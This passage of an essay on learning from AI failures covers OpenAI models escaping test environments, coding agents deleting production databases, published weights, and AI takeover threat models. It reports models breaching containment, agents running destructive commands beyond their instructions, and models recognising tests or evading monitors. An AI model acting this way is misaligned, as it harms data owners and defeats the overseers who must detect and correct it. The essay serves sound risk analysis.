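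These changes did not stop a research model from exploiting a configuration error on September 20 and gaining limited internet access. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half hours more. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had assumed in its written safety argument for the training run that the model could not reach the live internet.

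OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Later in October, it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's development.

Several of these changes respond to what went wrong in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that if a model reaches the internet, the system now automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and the output also stops if that system becomes unavailable. Teams of OpenAI's own models keep trying to break out, so that the company can find gaps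 before a model finds them during a training run. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

This sequence closely matches the steps of trial and error that Morone and Woodhouse described. OpenAI survived the error, noticed it, traced its cause and changed its practice, then repeated the process when the first correction was inadequate. The pauses this involved delayed its research.

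The episode is good evidence that a developer can learn from containment failures, though OpenAI does not claim that its test environments are now impossible to breach. It is much weaker evidence about the first critical try, because OpenAI could always shut the systems down, and even a shutdown that came two and a half hours late was soon enough. A system able to take control might not have left the company that much time.

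Other errors may be harder to notice. Christiano warns that AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them, and Gibbs reports that Christiano believes they already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to be looking for.

### What would show that lessons transfer

People can learn enough from small failures to prevent unrecoverable ones if both kinds have the same causes, the small ones are visible, and people can correct them faster than AI's abilities grow. Researchers can partly test each condition before any AI system can take control.

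The breaches of July and September both involved gaps in the barriers between a model and the internet. This is mildly encouraging, because OpenAI was still dealing with a familiar kind of problem. A takeover might exploit similar gaps, in which case closing them would help prevent it. But a takeover might also depend on abilities that earlier models lacked, such as persuading large numbers of people to help.

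Developers could test for shared causes by leaving a safeguard unchanged between generations of models. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of planted failures in the model it was designed for, then 94, 93 and 94 percent in the next three models. The developer would have some reason to expect it to work on the model after those. If the rates were 95, 85, 60 and 30 percent, what the developer learned from the first model would clearly apply less and less to later ones. The test is less informative if the developer readjusts the monitor for each new model, because high rates would then show only that the developer can fix failures after seeing them.

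Even a steady rate could drop suddenly in a system with a new kind of ability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges a version of this problem. The company wants evidence-based safety arguments like those in aviation and nuclear power, but says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

People could learn much less from tests if models can recognize them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks. If it can't distinguish tests from real use, 300 tests have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one failure. If it recognizes 95 percent of tests and behaves well in those, only about 15 of the 300 could reveal a failure, and the chance of seeing one falls to 14 percent.

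Failures in real use can also go unnoticed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other incidents, and the evaluation group Transluce reported further activity that OpenAI had not confirmed. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state cited at least 80 escapes from test environments. It is therefore unclear how many failures remain undiscovered.

A method biologists use to count animals could help estimate how many incidents have been missed. Suppose two teams search the same records independently. One finds 40 incidents, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 60. Together the teams found 50, so they probably missed about 10. The estimate is too low if some incidents are hard for both teams to see, as they would be if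 a system hid its actions.

OpenAI announced its first set of fixes 29 days after it discovered the July attack. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling about every four months, it will grow by about 18 percent in 29 days and about elevenfold in fourteen months, the time Congress took to pass the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Task length is only a rough measure of danger, but the comparison suggests that a developer's corrections could keep up where new laws would not.

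OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments set some rules now and strengthen them as they gain experience and AI's abilities grow. This would be lawmaking by trial and error, and to make corrections quickly enough, legislators might have to authorize a regulator in advance to tighten rules or order a pause without a new act each time.

The speed of a fix matters less than whether it prevents a recurrence. In OpenAI's case, the next disclosed breach came 33 days after the company announced its August changes. If such breaches became rarer and milder as models grew more capable, that would be evidence that correction was working. Fewer reports alone would not be enough, because models could also have become better at avoiding detection.

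A pause gives a developer time to correct its systems while their abilities stay the same. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). But one company's pause does not stop its rivals, and President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Christiano also warns that someone could steal a powerful model or the methods for building it. The developer might then be unable to stop others from using what was stolen, even if it stopped its own work.

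## Four AI harms tested for tail, size and recovery

Whether people can learn from an AI failure by trial and error depends on the failure. An AI agent might delete one company's data, or a model that thousands of companies use might fail everywhere at once. A developer might publish a model's weights, or people might permanently lose control of AI. These four harms differ in who suffers them, what limits the loss and whether the victim can recover.

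### An agent that deletes one company's data

On the night of 26 February 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the database behind the courses of DataTalks.Club, a training site for data engineers. Alexey Grigorev describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He managed the site's servers with Terraform, a program that keeps a file listing everything it has set up. He had switched computers and the file was still on the old one, so the agent found no record of the existing servers and began to create duplicates.

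Grigorev stopped the agent, told it to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old file across so the agent could compare the two sets. The agent loaded the old file and ran a command that destroys everything listed in it. The command deleted two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The lasting cost was a faster support plan, which added about 10 percent to the site's cloud bill.

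Two months later, another agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data. The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, and the agent used it to delete the database. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, but Railway recovered all the data.

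Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the founder of PocketOS announced the recovery on 27 April. The OECD's incident record of the same date, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still lists "significant data loss". Anyone who used early records like this one to estimate the damage from such accidents would overstate it.

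The victim in both cases is a company, and its owners can't normally lose more than the company is worth because the law limits their liability. That limit doesn't apply to customers' losses. If a company worth $5 million has 200 business customers and each loses $50,000, the customers lose $10 million in total. Across the economy, losses could still have a heavy tail because a few companies are worth vastly more than the rest.

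Recovery depends mostly on whether a copy of the data survives. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that months of work disappeared. A studio with enough money could edit the show again, but a small one might close.

Trial and error worked well in the two database cases. Grigorev noticed the loss within about an hour and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. The site now has separate backups, and a nightly test checks that one of them works. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, and it has extended this to deletions made by software.

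### Why review and repair cannot replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, offer a way to break down the risk from an agent. They adapt a formula that banks use for bad loans:

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × reach

The more steps an agent takes before anyone checks its work, the more likely it is to take a harmful action, just as a small chance of ruin adds up over repeated trials. Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the chance that nobody repairs it. Reach is the number of databases, accounts or customers the action can affect.

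Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, and each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting a database worth $1 million. The chance of a deletion is about 2 percent. If people notice the deletion in time in 95 percent of cases, and can restore the data in 90 percent of those, the average loss per deletion is $145,000. With one database in reach, the expected harm is about $2,900. An access token that opened ten similar databases would raise it to $29,000. With one database and no backup, it would be about $20,000.

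Multiplying separate averages like this can understate the risk, because the factors often get worse together. At DataTalks.Club, the command that deleted the database also deleted the backups. Nagaraj and Lee are mainly concerned with attackers, who can provoke a harmful action, hide it and widen the agent's access at once. In their simulation, the expected harm is 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occur in 3 percent of sessions but account for 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions. They chose the simulation's parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from real agents.

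They also prove that review and repair cannot replace prevention if an action is irreversible. Suppose a fraction p of an agent's sessions includes an irreversible action that costs at least θ, and a company looks at the worst fraction s of sessions. The average loss in those sessions is then at least:

θ × min(1, p/s)

In their example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59 percent and s is 1 percent. Irreversible actions occur in about 59 percent of the worst sessions, so the average loss in those sessions is at least about $30,000. The company will accept only $2,500. Reviewing the agent's work and undoing its mistakes can't bring the loss below $30,000, however much the company spends, so it has to prevent the irreversible actions, for example by denying the agent permission to take them. Prevention costs more than three times as much per unit as the other controls in the example, yet the cheapest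 acceptable design uses it to remove about 99 percent of the irreversible loss.

The proof assumes that review never stops an irreversible action before it happens. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that review can partly replace prevention if it blocks some of these actions. But many irreversible actions in the simulation cost far more than $50,000, and they bring the average loss in the worst sessions to about $148,000. Review would have to block more than 98 percent of these actions to reduce that average to $2,500.

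Grigorev's rule that only a person may run destructive commands counts as prevention in this model. Railway's 48-hour delay instead makes deletion reversible, so repair becomes useful again. A bank could similarly make large transfers reversible by holding them for two days.

Nagaraj and Lee's result applies to irreversible actions, most of which are recoverable. If an agent makes an irrevocable payment of $50,000, the company can still learn from the loss and stop the agent from making more payments.

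### One fault in every copy of a model

The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 shows what can happen when one piece of software fails everywhere at once, although it did not involve a fault in an AI model. On 19 July, the security company sent a faulty update to Windows computers. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had relied on tests from March. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by which time more than eight million devices had received it and crashed.

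Withdrawing the update did not restart those devices, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. About 99 percent of the affected security software was running again ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. The airlines among them lost an average of $143 million each, and the manufacturers an average of $6 million. The loss was catastrophic in size, but the economy recovered quickly.

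Losses from shared faults are likely to have a heavy tail, because most programs run on a few machines while some run on hundreds of millions. The largest possible loss therefore depends on how widely people use the system that fails.

That cap is hard to calculate even for familiar technology. Doan and Day (2024) report in *The worst IT catastrophe ever* that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. If losses grew in proportion to the number of devices, a fault in every copy of Windows would cost the Fortune 500 more than $540 billion. But the outage affected 125 of those companies, which lost an average of about $44 million each. If all 500 had lost that much, the total would have been $22 billion, about 1/25 of the first estimate.

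An AI model that runs on its provider's servers might be easier to repair, since the provider could return every customer to the previous version at once. However, its faults might also be harder to notice. A crashed computer is obvious, whereas a model that recommends the wrong dose for one patient in a thousand could go on doing so for months. If a fault costs users a total of $1 million an hour, they lose $1.3 million after 78 minutes and $1.4 billion after 60 days.

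Faults can also spread between agents. Nagaraj and Lee model agents that share tools and exchange messages. Suppose a compromised agent can reach 10 others through shared tools, with a 6 percent chance of compromising each, and can send misleading messages to 20 others, with a 3 percent chance of persuading each. On average it causes 0.6 further failures through tools and 0.6 through messages, or 1.2 in total. If the total is below 1, chains of failures die out, but above 1 they can spread to a large part of the network. A company that checked only the shared tools would find an average of 0.6 and wrongly conclude that failures would die out.

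A heavy tail could arise this way. In a simple model where each failure causes exactly one more on average, the chance that a chain exceeds n failures falls roughly as n^(−1/2) until the chain runs out of agents to reach. That is a tail exponent of 0.5, the same as in the capped Pareto example.

Companies can lower the cap by relying on different models. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms shared one model and a single failure cost them $1 billion. If they split equally among four models with unrelated faults, each fault would cost $250 million. Faults would be four times as frequent, so the expected loss would not change, but firms that could together recover from a $500 million loss would survive any one fault. For this reason, Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting shared dependence in advance. They also show that agents built on different models can still fail together if they copy one another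 more under stress.

Technicians could repair the damage from the CrowdStrike outage because most computers, and the electricity and telephone networks, were still working. A fault that disabled those networks for months could do far more lasting damage, even if it affected fewer machines.

### Published weights

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its AI model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Like any release of model weights, this cannot be undone. A month later, the model ranked first among those with public weights on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

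To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. That doubled the failure rate, but the previous model had scored only 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Removing the material was still a sensible form of prevention because it affects every copy of the model, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model on the missing material.

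The possible victims include anyone whom a user of the model attacks. The tail is probably heavy, because researchers have found heavy tails in losses from cyberattacks, but a model that has been public for a month has no useful record of its own. The developer cannot cap the loss, because it cannot impose a spending limit on other people's copies or switch them off. The harm is limited by what the model can do, how well people defend themselves, and how much more it lets attackers do than the models they already have. These limits can change as users improve the model and defenders improve their security.

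Misuse of a model can do more damage if its release is irreversible. Suppose people misuse a model in ways that cause $100 million of damage a year. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer might withdraw it after a month, when the damage is about $8 million. If the weights are public, people can only strengthen their defences. If this halves the annual damage each year, the total approaches $200 million, or 24 times as much. A country could easily recover from that, even though the release can't be undone.

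The comparison changes if defences don't improve. Suppose developers publish one such model every year and each permanently adds $100 million to the yearly damage. The yearly damage reaches $1 billion after ten years and keeps growing. If defences instead halve the damage from each model every year, the yearly total never exceeds $200 million.

People may also be slow to learn which release caused the harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can examine how customers use it, but it can't see what someone does with a private copy. Investigators might discover an attack without ever learning which model the attacker used.

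Publishing a model's weights could cause unrecoverable harm if the model gave users an ability that nobody could defend against in time. According to Trout and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own. They add that experts fear future models will gain dangerous abilities in fields such as synthetic biology. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days, but developing a new vaccine takes much longer. If published weights let many people create a pandemic capable of ending civilization, developers might never get the chance to apply what they learned to a later release.

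### Permanent loss of control

A permanent loss of control over a capable AI system is unrecoverable by definition. The harm is capped only at total loss, so the cap offers no protection. The shape of the tail hardly matters, because such a loss of control either happens or does not.

People disagree about how much harm an AI takeover would do, but the harm would be unrecoverable whether or not most people survived. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die, because a system with other goals would use up the resources people need and have no reason to spare them. Others reply that keeping people alive would use very few of the system's resources, so even a slight concern for people might be enough for it to spare them. In a 2023 post, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 percent, which implies that about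 half of takeovers would leave most people alive. Christiano now considers a takeover more likely than he did then.

The probability depends on whether an AI system would try to take control, whether it would succeed, and whether it could keep control permanently. Someone who answers 50, 40 and 50 percent gets an overall risk of 10 percent. Someone who answers 10, 10 and 20 percent gets 0.2 percent, fifty times lower, although no single answer differs by more than a factor of five.

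Those who think an AI is likely to try to seize power point out that training can reward high scores instead of what people want, and that almost any goal is easier with more power. Sceptics answer that a model can cheat on a task without any ambitions beyond it. People also disagree about whether an attempt would succeed. Pessimists expect a capable system to run many copies of itself and break into computers faster than people could repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that power also depends on access to money, machines and institutions, which people can withhold, and that defenders will have AI too.

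There is less discussion of whether an AI takeover would last. A system that ran the world's computers, factories and police could block every attempt to remove it, and it would not die of old age. But it might depend on people for electricity and computer chips for years, and rival AI systems might oppose it. If people regained control in that time, the takeover would be catastrophic but recoverable.

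In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, a permanent takeover has the greatest possible reach and no chance of repair. Nagaraj and Lee also extend their result on prevention to events that arise at random over time. If irreversible disasters arise at a steady rate of 1 percent a year and nobody can intervene before they are complete, the chance of at least one within 50 years is 39 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it is 5 percent. Better monitoring changes neither figure, so people can reduce the risk only by lowering the rate, for example by keeping AI systems away from critical infrastructure or by not building the most dangerous ones.

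The assumption that nobody can intervene is doubtful, though. A takeover might require many steps, and people could stop it early, as OpenAI stopped its escaped agents in 2026. If monitoring stopped 90 percent of attempts that would otherwise succeed, a risk of 1 percent a year would fall to 0.1 percent.

That success might not last. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of cyberattacks, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort switches to irreversible actions when detection improves. An AI system that knew what its monitors catch might do the same, and people might not notice the attempt until it had succeeded. So although monitoring is worth having, it is a poor reason to give a system the means to take control.

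Money is little help either. Trout and colleagues suggest covering loss-of-control scenarios with special arrangements such as catastrophe bonds, but people can use a payout only while they still have the power to rebuild.

Unrecoverable harm can also build up over time from multiple AI systems. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that many smaller harms from AI could gradually weaken a society until it collapses and cannot recover.

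### What would change the classification

A single new fact could move each of these cases into a different class:

| Harm | Victim | Tail and cap | Recovery | Would people notice in time? | Fact that would change its class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's data | The company | Heavy across companies; capped for the owners at the company's value | Likely if a copy survives | Usually, because the data are missing | No copy survives and the company cannot afford to replace the data, so the harm is unrecoverable for the company |
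| A widely used model fails everywhere | Its users and their customers | Heavy; the cap rises with the number of users | Likely while repair systems work | Quickly for a crash, perhaps not for wrong answers | The fault disables the systems that people need for repairs, which could make the harm unrecoverable |
| A developer publishes a model's weights | Anyone whom users of the model harm | Probably heavy; no firm cap | Likely if defences improve | Perhaps not, because use is private | The model gives users a civilization-ending ability that nobody can defend against in time, so the harm could be unrecoverable |
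| People permanently lose control of AI | Humanity | Either happens or does not; the cap is total loss | Impossible by definition | Perhaps not | People keep an independent way to regain control, so the harm is recoverable, though it may still be catastrophic |
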